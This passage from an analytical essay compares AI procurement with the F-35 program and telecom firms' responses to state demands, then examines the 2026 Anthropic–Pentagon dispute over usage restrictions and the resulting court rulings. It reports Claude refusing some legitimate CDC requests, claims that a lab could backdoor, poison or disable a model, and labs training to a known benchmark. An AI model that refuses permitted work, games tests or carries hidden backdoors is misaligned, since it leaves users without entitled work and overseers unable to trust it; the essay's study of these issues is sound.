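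Lockheed is only partly responsible for the program's problems. The program office says that for years it and the services bought aircraft but neglected spare parts and repair shops. Pratt & Whitney has met its targets for engine support since 2022, according to Defense News' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026), so depending on one supplier doesn't always lead to bad service. Lockheed told Task & Purpose that the F-35 is combat-proven and the most affordable way to keep the United States and its allies ahead. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that the Pentagon got a good deal, because a buyer with no alternative can get poor terms even on an excellent product.

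The government also struggles to track what it owns. GAO's *F-35 Program*, published in November 2026, found that the Pentagon lacks complete or reliable records of about 26 million F-35 parts, worth some $31 billion, at more than 700 sites. Contractors run many of these sites, and officials have based some inventories on data from the contractors. The program office did not know what had happened to lost parts worth over $85 million that GAO had reported in 2023.

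### What an AI buyer could repeat

An AI contract can create the same dependence through rights to the model. Suppose an agency pays a lab to fine-tune a model by training it further on the agency's intelligence reports. If the lab keeps the new weights, the agency can take its reports to a competitor but must pay for the training again. Owning the weights may not be enough, because the agency also needs the software, documentation and test results to maintain the model. The Department of Defense's *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition* (2025), as quoted in the law firm PilieroMazza's *DOD Releases Intellectual Property Guidebook*, gives a general warning that a program without the data and rights to hold a competition is forced to rely on a single source.

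Integration costs also tie an agency to its supplier. Suppose an agency's current lab and a rival offer equally good models, and the rival would charge $50 million. If switching would cost the agency another $20 million in new software connections, security reviews and staff training, the current lab can charge up to $70 million before the agency would save money by leaving. Burr & Forman's *DoD Updates Guidance on Acquisition of Contractor Technical Data and Associated Data Rights* describes how the Pentagon wants to limit this problem in weapons by requiring common components and standards, so that companies can compete to supply each part. A common interface would help with AI too, but an agency would still have to retest every important task because two models can respond differently to the same instructions.

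In AI, it is probably even easier to meet performance measures without delivering what the buyer wanted. A lab can train its model to do well on a known benchmark, or negotiate a list of failures that don't count. If the contract excludes errors caused by "unusual" user requests, for instance, somebody has to decide which requests were unusual, and the lab will usually have better records than the ministry. The ministry could reduce this risk by keeping its tests secret and changing them often, but it would need staff who can write them.

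### The August 2025 guide to AI rights

In August 2025, the Pentagon issued a supplement to its guidebook called *Intellectual Property Strategies for Artificial Intelligence Programs*. It is meant to avoid the F-35's mistake by having officials decide before signing a contract what they will need over a system's whole life. If a program expects to retrain a model or move it to another platform, its plan should cover rights to the training data, model weights and documentation. The aims might be to avoid vendor lock, let the government or an outside company modify the system, or share it with allies. Officials are also supposed to explain to vendors why they want particular rights, weigh the cost, and protect privately developed technology.

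The lawyer Roland Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, counts nine references to retraining in the guide's 15 pages. His main complaint is that the guide doesn't specify whether the lab, the Pentagon or a contractor that competes with the lab would do the retraining. Whoever retrains a model can remove its refusals. Trope gives the example of a model built for aerial reconnaissance that the military retrains to select targets for an armed drone, against the developer's understanding of the deal. He suspects that the guide's mention of rights to "modify the model's behavior" is aimed at this kind of retraining. He may be reading too much into the phrase, since fixing an ordinary error also modifies a model's behavior, but a general contractual right to retrain would permit both.

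Trope otherwise finds the guide careful and balanced. He calls the Pentagon's strategy conflicted mostly because of what came later. Under the guide, officials negotiate rights and uses in advance, and companies can rely on the agreed terms. But in January 2026 the defense secretary ordered "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts. The department then threatened Anthropic over restrictions the department had earlier accepted. Trope argues that labs will now doubt whether negotiated limits will last. If he is right, the Pentagon will find it harder to buy the rights the guide recommends.

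### Where the comparison breaks down

AI labs have a stronger claim to control their technology than the F-35's contractor does, because they pay for most of their own development. The US government rarely owns a contractor's intellectual property. It receives a license instead, and PilieroMazza explains that the rights it gets depend partly on who funded the work. Broadly, they are widest when the government paid for everything and narrowest when the company did. The government could have demanded extensive data for the F-35, which was developed largely with public money, but it has to buy comparable rights to a commercial AI model from a lab that can refuse to sell them.

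Broad rights may also cost more than they are worth. One standard license lets every federal agency, and contractors working for any of them, use the material for government purposes. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2026) notes that this is usually far more than one program needs, and that the price may be prohibitive. If a frontier lab granted such a license, the contractors who gained access could include its direct competitors. The Pentagon is exploring narrower licenses, negotiated for a particular need. These seem more realistic for AI, though they could again leave out uses that nobody foresaw.

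Private funding does help the state in one respect, because an agency that has only paid for access to a model can leave its supplier without abandoning decades of public investment.

Commercial revenue also gives the labs more power relative to the government. Lockheed earns about a quarter of its sales from the F-35 and cannot sell the aircraft to anyone without the US government's approval, so both sides would suffer badly if they stopped working together. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's ran for two years, and within months investors valued the company at $380 billion. Losing such a contract would do little direct damage to a lab that size, so the government has less influence as a customer than it has over Lockheed. It can still threaten a lab's other business, which matters much more to the company.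 But commercial sales also help officials, who can compare the price they pay with what other buyers pay.

Labs replace their models quickly, which mostly helps the buyer. If the agency in the earlier example must spend $12 million to retest and adapt its systems for its current lab's next model anyway, switching to the rival costs only $8 million more. The most the lab can charge then falls from $70 million to $58 million. This assumes that competitors with similar models exist. Rapid replacement also makes owning a model less useful, because weights the Pentagon acquires today may be well behind the best commercial systems within a year.

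Under the January 2026 order, the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their public release. This repeats the F-35 program's problem of buying before testing is complete. The consequences should be easier to reverse with AI models, because an agency that keeps the old model available can return to it in an afternoon, while Lockheed has to repair aircraft one by one.

Early evidence suggests that replacing an AI supplier is much easier than replacing Lockheed, but not always quick. In February 2026, the government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to do so. According to Trope, one of Anthropic's partners immediately switched a system used by the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model.

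## Telephone and internet companies faced with state demands, 2001 to 2025

Lockheed and the weapons contractors made what the government ordered, but states also make demands of companies that, like AI labs, mainly serve other customers. Since 2001, American and Israeli officials have wanted telephone and internet companies to hand over their customers' messages, break into a phone, interpret drone footage and store millions of intercepted calls. In some cases a court could punish the company for refusing, and in others the company was free to refuse or stop the work.

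### AT&T: cooperation without a court order

In October 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect some Americans' international calls and emails. The NSA did not seek the court orders that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally required. It also wanted records of who had called whom. The agency needed the phone companies' help because the traffic ran through their networks, and AT&T cooperated. Officials gave the companies letters stating that the president had authorized the program and, in all but one case, that the attorney general had found it lawful.

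Few people at AT&T knew about the warrantless surveillance program. Mark Klein, a technician in San Francisco, worked out that equipment there was copying internet traffic into a room that ordinary staff could not enter. The New York Times revealed the program in December 2005, and Klein took his documents to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, which sued AT&T. Dozens of suits against phone companies followed. One of the laws at issue set minimum damages of $1,000 per person, so a successful suit on behalf of ten million customers could have cost AT&T $10 billion.

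Congress removed that risk in 2008 with the FISA Amendments Act, which required judges to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had received a written assurance of the kind AT&T got. The company did not have to show that the program was legal. Supporters argued that a company asked for help in an emergency cannot check a classified legal opinion, and might refuse next time if it could not rely on the government's assurance. Opponents replied that the suits were one of the few ways to get a court to examine the program. AT&T paid no damages and continued to cooperate. In documents that Edward Snowden leaked, the NSA praised the company's "extreme willingness to help."

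### Qwest and Yahoo: two refusals in secret

Joseph Nacchio, chief executive of Qwest, a phone company serving 14 mostly western states, refused to give the NSA the company's call records. According to USA Today, which broke the story in 2006, Qwest's lawyers asked the agency to take its request to the surveillance court, and officials declined because the court might not agree. Nacchio's successor ended the talks in 2004. The NSA went without Qwest's records but still had help from larger companies.

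Nacchio later claimed that the NSA had punished Qwest by denying it a contract, and that the first request came in February 2001, months before the September 11 attacks. He made these claims while defending himself against insider trading charges, and a jury convicted him in 2007. No court tested the claim of retaliation, so the consequences of the refusal for Qwest remain unknown.

Yahoo faced a demand with much firmer legal backing. The Protect America Act of 2007 let the government direct internet companies to hand over the communications of people it believed to be abroad, without individual warrants. Yahoo refused, arguing that the demand violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The surveillance court ordered it to comply in April 2008. Yahoo appealed and still did not comply, so the government proposed a fine of $250,000 a day, doubling every week.

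Under that schedule, the fines would total $1.75 million × (2ⁿ − 1) after n weeks. Yahoo would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and $7.2 billion after twelve, roughly its entire revenue for 2008. The government would also have been certain to notice a refusal, since the data would not have arrived. Yahoo began to comply in May and lost its appeal in August. The appeal court published a censored ruling in 2009 that left out Yahoo's name. The public learned the name only in 2013, and the threatened fine stayed secret until 2014.

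Reuters reported in 2016 that Yahoo had given in to a later demand, secretly building software in 2015 to search all incoming email for US intelligence. According to Reuters, executives complied partly because they expected to lose another court fight, and Yahoo's own security team at first thought hackers had installed the software. Yahoo called the report misleading.

### Apple: a public fight over one phone

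In February 2016, a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. Apple had already given the FBI the phone's online backups. The FBI wanted Apple to write a version of its software that would allow unlimited guesses at the passcode. Apple estimated that this would take six to ten employees two to four weeks.

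Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, refused in an open letter. He argued that the software could unlock other phones, and that a court that could order it could order much else. The FBI replied that it wanted access to a single phone and that Apple could keep the software. Before any higher court ruled, the FBI paid an outside company to open the phone, reportedly for about $1 million, and the government dropped the case. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had not fully explored its other options before going to court.

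Apple has largely kept to its position. It refused a similar request in 2020, and the FBI again got in without Apple's help. In February 2025, after Britain reportedly issued a secret order for access to encrypted backups, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers rather than build a way in.

### Google: staff against Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to find people and vehicles in drone footage. Google joined in 2017 under an ordinary contract, so no law required it to stay. The work was not widely known inside the company until early 2018, when employees began to discuss it and the press reported on it. About 4,000 employees signed a letter saying Google should not be in the business of war, and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also pledged not to build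 AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

The employees had power because Google competed fiercely for AI researchers, who could easily find work elsewhere. They are the indispensable managers in Hart's theory, and they used that position to oppose their employer's contract. The direct cost to Google was small at first, but according to one leaked email, the work could grow to $250 million a year. The Pentagon continued with other companies. Palantir, which makes data analysis software, became the main one, and by 2025 its Maven contract had a ceiling of about $1.3 billion.

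Google returned to military work in 2022, when it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract. It did not drop its pledge on weapons and surveillance until February 2025, when it argued that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security. By then, its staff had lost some influence. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people over protests against its cloud contract with Israel, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Nimbus*.

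### Microsoft and Unit 8200: a use the supplier did not detect

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's counterpart to the NSA, was a customer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Engineers from both organizations then built a separate area of Azure for the unit, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. The unit, which had previously been able to store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, could now store those of millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

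Intelligence sources told the reporters officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza, and several said the system had saved Israeli lives. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Microsoft expected the relationship to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

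Microsoft had already investigated its work for the Israeli military after earlier press reports and employee protests. In May 2025, it announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that the defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service (Microsoft, 2025). It admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did in a government cloud that other companies supplied. But the recordings were on Microsoft's own cloud, so neither gap explains why the review missed them.

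After the joint investigation appeared on August 6, 2025, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second review. The company's president, Brad Smith, explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers examined Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages, but not the ministry's files. They found evidence about storage in the Netherlands and AI services that supported parts of the reporting. On September 25, Microsoft cut off the services involved. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose outside sources "had information we could not access" because of the company's privacy commitments to customers.

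A cloud provider that makes these commitments knows how much storage a customer rents and where, but has promised not to look at the contents. Few businesses would trust it with their data otherwise. However, Microsoft knew too little partly because it failed to investigate. It held the billing records all along, and they became useful only after journalists had told the company what to look for.

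Some Microsoft staff probably knew more than headquarters did. The company's engineers were in daily contact with the unit, and some had served in it. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at the Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to be told exactly what the data was, but could easily guess from a request to store huge numbers of audio files. Microsoft denied knowing of the surveillance and said that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the 2021 meeting. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an analysis by the British human rights institute IHRB, argues that the first review failed partly because the best-informed people disclosed the least.

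Headquarters thus had a hidden-information problem with its own subsidiary. The head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after an internal inquiry into whether local managers had been open about the ministry's use of Azure, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Several governance managers also left, and Microsoft France took temporary charge. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promises to review national security contracts more closely before signing them and to give employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns. It is also reviewing how it manages security clearances outside the United States. An engineer with a foreign clearance may know what the customer is doing but be legally unable to tell headquarters.

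The cutoff came too late to affect the recordings. According to extracts from the Guardian's reporting published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Unit 8200 appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli army answered the Guardian's questions. Most of Microsoft's other work for the military continued, as a critic quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025) complained.

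Israel had prepared for such refusals. Its officials worried that European human rights laws might force a cloud company to restrict its services. Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's cloud contract, in 2021. According to leaked documents described in The Wire, the contract bars both companies from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaches their terms of service. A Google spokesperson, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, has said that Israeli ministries agree to follow Google's terms, but if the leaked documents are accurate, Google has little power to enforce them.

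Microsoft lost business over the cutoff. Israeli defense units have reportedly moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, and Globes expected the ministry to renew its contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026. More civilian ministries are leaving too, according to Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026). Microsoft would probably have lost some of this business anyway, since it had lost the Nimbus contract four years before the cutoff.

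Employees had protested for months. According to Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud*, they interrupted Nadella's speech at a conference and occupied Smith's office, and Microsoft then fired four of them. IHRB credits outside journalism rather than internal criticism for the company's decision. The timing supports that view, but the journalists relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company, so staff may have had more influence by talking to reporters than by petitioning managers. Servers in Europe also exposed Microsoft to European privacy law, which gave it a financial reason to act. A year later, KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that protest organizers were still demanding that the company cut its remaining military ties.

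### Why some refusals held

The companies' responses only partly fit a pattern of meeting secret demands that had legal backing and refusing in public when officials wanted something new. Yahoo's surrender, Apple's open letter and Anthropic's public refusal of new contract terms in 2026 broadly fit. AT&T's cooperation does too, although it cooperated without a court order. But Qwest refused in secret, and Microsoft withdrew a service it had provided for about three years.

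The prospect of punishment explains the outcomes better. Yahoo gave in when it faced a fine that could have destroyed it, while Google and Microsoft risked only lost sales. Apple did defy a court order, but the order rested on a disputed reading of an old law, and the government withdrew before any judge imposed a penalty. Publicity probably helped Apple too, because customers could see it defending their privacy, whereas Yahoo had to fight in secret.

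The six known cases are a poor guide to how often companies cooperate, because the press may discover refusals more or less often than it discovers cooperation. Suppose that companies secretly meet 90 of every 100 demands and refuse 10. If the press discovers 3 of the 90 and 3 of the 10, half of the known cases will be refusals. Refusals can also stay secret, as Qwest's did for years, so the known cases could either understate or overstate cooperation. The surveillance court had better evidence, because it knew of every order it had issued. In August 2013, one of its judges wrote that no company had ever challenged an order to hand over phone records in bulk. The court had been issuing those orders since 2006. This suggests that companies usually comply with secret legal orders, but it isn't evidence of how they respond to informal requests.

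After most refusals, someone else did the work. The NSA had other phone companies, the FBI hired a hacking firm, the Pentagon turned to Palantir, and Unit 8200 reportedly chose Amazon. A lab that refuses a government therefore has little power if a rival will accept the same job, but much more if the government has no good substitute, as Ukraine found with Starlink.

An AI lab that runs its model in its own data center could detect more than Microsoft did, because every request passes through the model and software can flag forbidden uses. The lab would first need a contract that lets it monitor requests and act on what it finds. Judging by the Nimbus terms, a determined state will try to rule out such action before it signs.

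Apple's policy has lasted longer than Google's, probably because Apple sells privacy and has designed its phones so that it cannot easily unlock them. Google's products did not depend on its pledge in a similar way, so the company could drop it once military contracts became more attractive and its staff had less power to object.

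## Anthropic and the Department of War: the dispute over usage restrictions

Google left Project Maven by letting a contract expire. In 2026, Anthropic wanted to keep working for the Pentagon, but only if its contract still barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine identifies a target, decides that it meets the criteria for attack and fires. The Department of War rejected both exceptions. When the talks failed, it went beyond switching suppliers and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created to guard against saboteurs. By the end of September, one federal court had struck down the designation under one law, and another had upheld it under a different law.

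The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* that Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27, 2026 is the fullest public account of the dispute. She relied on the parties' emails, internal Pentagon memos and sworn statements, and the two sides agreed on most of the facts.

### From cleared supplier to supply chain risk

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. By January 2026, Anthropic's rules for this work were looser than its rules for ordinary customers and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as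 dangerous at the time. Its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

The dispute began that fall, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. These arguments were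 mostly about what Claude could safely do, but Anthropic also said that giving way would betray its founding purpose.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule by ordering officials, in a memorandum on AI strategy, to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. The order appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." The memorandum probably made a compromise harder, because every other lab could ask for any exception that Michael granted Anthropic.

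When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never claim a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The Act, passed in 1950, lets the president make companies put defense orders first.

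Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic," which, read literally, covered work unrelated to defense.

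On March 2, the first business day after the designation, Michael wrote a four-page memo justifying it, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That same day, Anthropic received formal notice that it had been designated a national security risk.

### Who could see the model, and who could change it

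Anthropic limits the use of Claude by training the model to refuse some requests, running software that monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and making customers agree to a usage policy. The software was of almost no use to Anthropic at the Pentagon. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. According to the district court, Anthropic also cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and once a model is running on the department's systems, the company cannot alter it or shut it down. The two disputed restrictions were therefore purely contractual. In terms of the condition p·F ≥ g, Anthropic's own chance of detecting a breach was close to zero.

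The Pentagon had much better information. The department and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model on prompts that imitate real tasks before the department approves it. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. A model already in use does not change by itself, and the department decides whether to replace it with a newer one.

These facts weaken the main argument in Michael's memo. He had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations," and that the model might contain backdoors. The Pentagon's records contained no explanation of how Anthropic could do this. Michael repeated the warning in a sworn statement on March 17 but dropped it from his next one, a week later. From then on, the government argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of the model. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier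 than any other "black box" AI model.

The worry about future versions is harder to dismiss. Tests can show that a model performs the tasks officials tried, but they can't rule out a refusal in a situation nobody thought of. The Pentagon can decline a new version it distrusts, but then it keeps an aging model while its adversaries improve theirs. The appeals court majority took this point seriously, writing that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). This is another case of Hart's problem of the indispensable manager, with Anthropic's researchers in that role.

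However, every other lab also trains its models out of the government's sight, so switching from Claude to a competitor would still leave the government unable to see how its model was trained. The government therefore had to argue that it trusted Anthropic less than the other labs, and it had two incidents to support this.

In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The appeals court cited such refusals as evidence that Anthropic's training had stopped government users from doing their work. Lin gave the incident little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and nothing suggested that the agency was unhappy with the result. The episode still shows that trained refusals can unintentionally obstruct a legitimate user. An "any lawful use" clause would not prevent this,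 because a contract doesn't change what a model has learned to refuse.

The other incident followed the January 3, 2026, military operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the Maduro raid, though Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Michael wrote that the questions raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Lin found no record of what the executive was worried about and no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop anything. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

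An officer planning the next raid might still feel uneasy about a supplier that asks questions about the last one. Anthropic had added to this concern in December, when, by Michael's account, its leaders said the Pentagon could call in real time to request an exception to one of the two restrictions. Michael described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain," while Lin regarded it as an offer to relax the policy. It was arguably both, because a clause that allows exceptions makes a contract less rigid but also lets whoever grants them decide the cases the contract left open.

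### Which threat had force

Losing the Pentagon agreement would have done Anthropic little financial harm. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of the company's revenue, which Anthropic put at a rate of about $14 billion a year in February 2026.

Anthropic told the district court that if all the measures stood, including the wider ban, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected with the Pentagon, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars." Even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the most the agreement could have paid in a year. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about staying associated with it. Anthropic had an interest in making its losses look large, and the government pointed out that its revenue kept growing in the spring.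 Lin replied that she had suspended the measures on March 26, so the growth showed little about what they would have done.

Her answer is only partly convincing. Hegseth had designated the company under two laws, and her order covered only one. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the other. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war. Anthropic grew while that designation was still in force, which suggests that a ban limited to Pentagon work costs the company far less than the billions it feared. Most of the danger came from the president's order to all agencies and from Hegseth's attempt to make military contractors boycott the company.

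The boycott was also the measure with the weakest legal basis. In court, the government conceded that no statute authorized it. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, published by the law firm Wiley, lists other concessions. The Justice Department accepted that the designation under the first law did not stop contractors from using Claude for commercial work, for work for other agencies, or even as a general tool to write software for a military system.

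An unlawful threat can still put pressure on a company until a judge suspends it. If the measures would have cost Anthropic $2 billion, spread evenly over the last ten months of 2026, each month they remained in force would have cost $200 million, as much as the entire two-year agreement was worth. Lin acted 17 days after Anthropic sued, but a smaller company, or one with a slower judge, might have had to give in before a ruling.

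The government also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have forced Anthropic to keep supplying Claude to the Pentagon, whereas a ban would have deprived the Pentagon of it. Lin thought that Hegseth could not sincerely have believed both that the company was essential to national security and that it might sabotage the military. The two threats do conflict as statements of belief, but they are compatible as bargaining tactics, because a buyer that depends on a supplier has reason both to compel it and to fear it. The government did not carry out its threat to use the act, so no court has decided whether the act can make a lab drop a usage restriction or retrain a model.

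### Two laws with different words

Hegseth based the designation on two statutes. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, when it worried that a global technology industry had left the Pentagon's systems open to attack. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and heads of other agencies can also use it. Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress sends challenges under the 2018 law directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. That court ruled on September 25, 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

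| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | District Court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, by 2 to 1 |
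| Does an open refusal count? | No, because the law targets covert, hostile acts | Yes, because motive is irrelevant |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it needed notice beforehand | Yes, later notice was enough |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin's reading of the older law depended on the meaning of "adversary" and "sabotage." The Pentagon's own instructions from 2012 described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements." Anthropic had told the department exactly what it would not agree to, in months of polite emails between the two sides. Lin found nothing in the government's reasoning that connected an open refusal to secret sabotage. She wrote that the statute would no longer limit the secretary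 if a supplier became an adversary whenever it asked awkward questions or insisted on a contract term.

The D.C. Circuit was applying the 2018 law, whose broader wording covers "any person," including a friendly American company. Because Anthropic shapes Claude's design through training that makes it refuse some tasks, the majority concluded that the company could "manipulate" the product so as to "deny" its function, as the law describes. According to Bot Mutiny, the judges accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but said that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the older law.

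The two courts also emphasized different facts. Lin focused on the contractual restrictions, which Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. The majority focused on the refusals Anthropic builds into the model and on the argument about the overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The government's complaint was at first about the usage terms, which are separate from trained refusals. But training also affects whether a model obeys, so the majority was entitled to consider it.

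The majority's reading seems to cover every frontier lab, which is a serious drawback. All of them train their models to refuse some requests, and on this reading that counts as manipulating the product. The remaining safeguard is that an agency head must find the exclusion necessary and determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Lin had looked for evidence that the Pentagon considered such measures and found only boilerplate. The majority required little more than that, and accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to a slow inquiry into how each contractor used Claude.

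The majority can point out that Congress wrote "adversary" in one law and "any person" in the next, and courts usually assume that such a change is deliberate. Kevin Frazier (2026) disputes the result in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements point to a different kind of threat.

### Speech and notice

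Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Hegseth had accused the company in his post of "a master class in arrogance" and sanctimonious rhetoric. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The two restrictions had been in place for two years without causing alarm, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Lin found further evidence in the government lawyers' argument that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the risk, and the refusal to sign cannot fully explain the designation.

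The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy but held that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term. The February 24 meeting supports this view. Hegseth named the penalty in advance and tied it to the term, and he did not demand that Anthropic stop talking to reporters. He also threatened to cut Anthropic off from other agencies, so even the breadth of the ban may have started as pressure over the contract. Still, the language of the posts and the memo makes it hard to believe that Anthropic's criticism played no part. Under the test that Lin applied, once speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, the government had to prove that it would have imposed the same punishment without the speech. That is difficult to prove because the official justification includes a complaint about the press.

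Lin and the appeals court similarly disagreed about notice. Lin found that Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about backdoors if the Pentagon had shown it the memo first. The company learned of the decision's factual basis only after it sued. The appeals court replied that an earlier hearing would have made no difference, because the Pentagon sent its materials on March 19, considered Anthropic's response, and refused on June 3 to change its decision. This is probably true, but it is unflattering to the Pentagon, which kept its decision even though the government had stopped relying on the memo's main technical claim by June.

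Another weakness was that Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating the contract, although Pentagon rules for the older law require one from the under secretary for intelligence. An official in that position would be tempted to treat a difficult negotiation as a security threat, and an independent assessor might have asked an engineer whether the backdoor existed. Michael said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a 2025 reorganization, but the Pentagon had not changed the rule.

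### The dissent and the request for a new hearing

When the court heard the case in May, Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao, by contrast, described Claude as "a fundamental black box," and Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable.

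In her dissent, Henderson argued that Anthropic did not meet the definition in the 2018 law. "Manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," so she thought it should also be limited to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. The list supports her less than she suggests, because it also includes "extract data," which a company can do openly and without malice. But her reading would explain why Congress used such sinister language in a law about buying computers.

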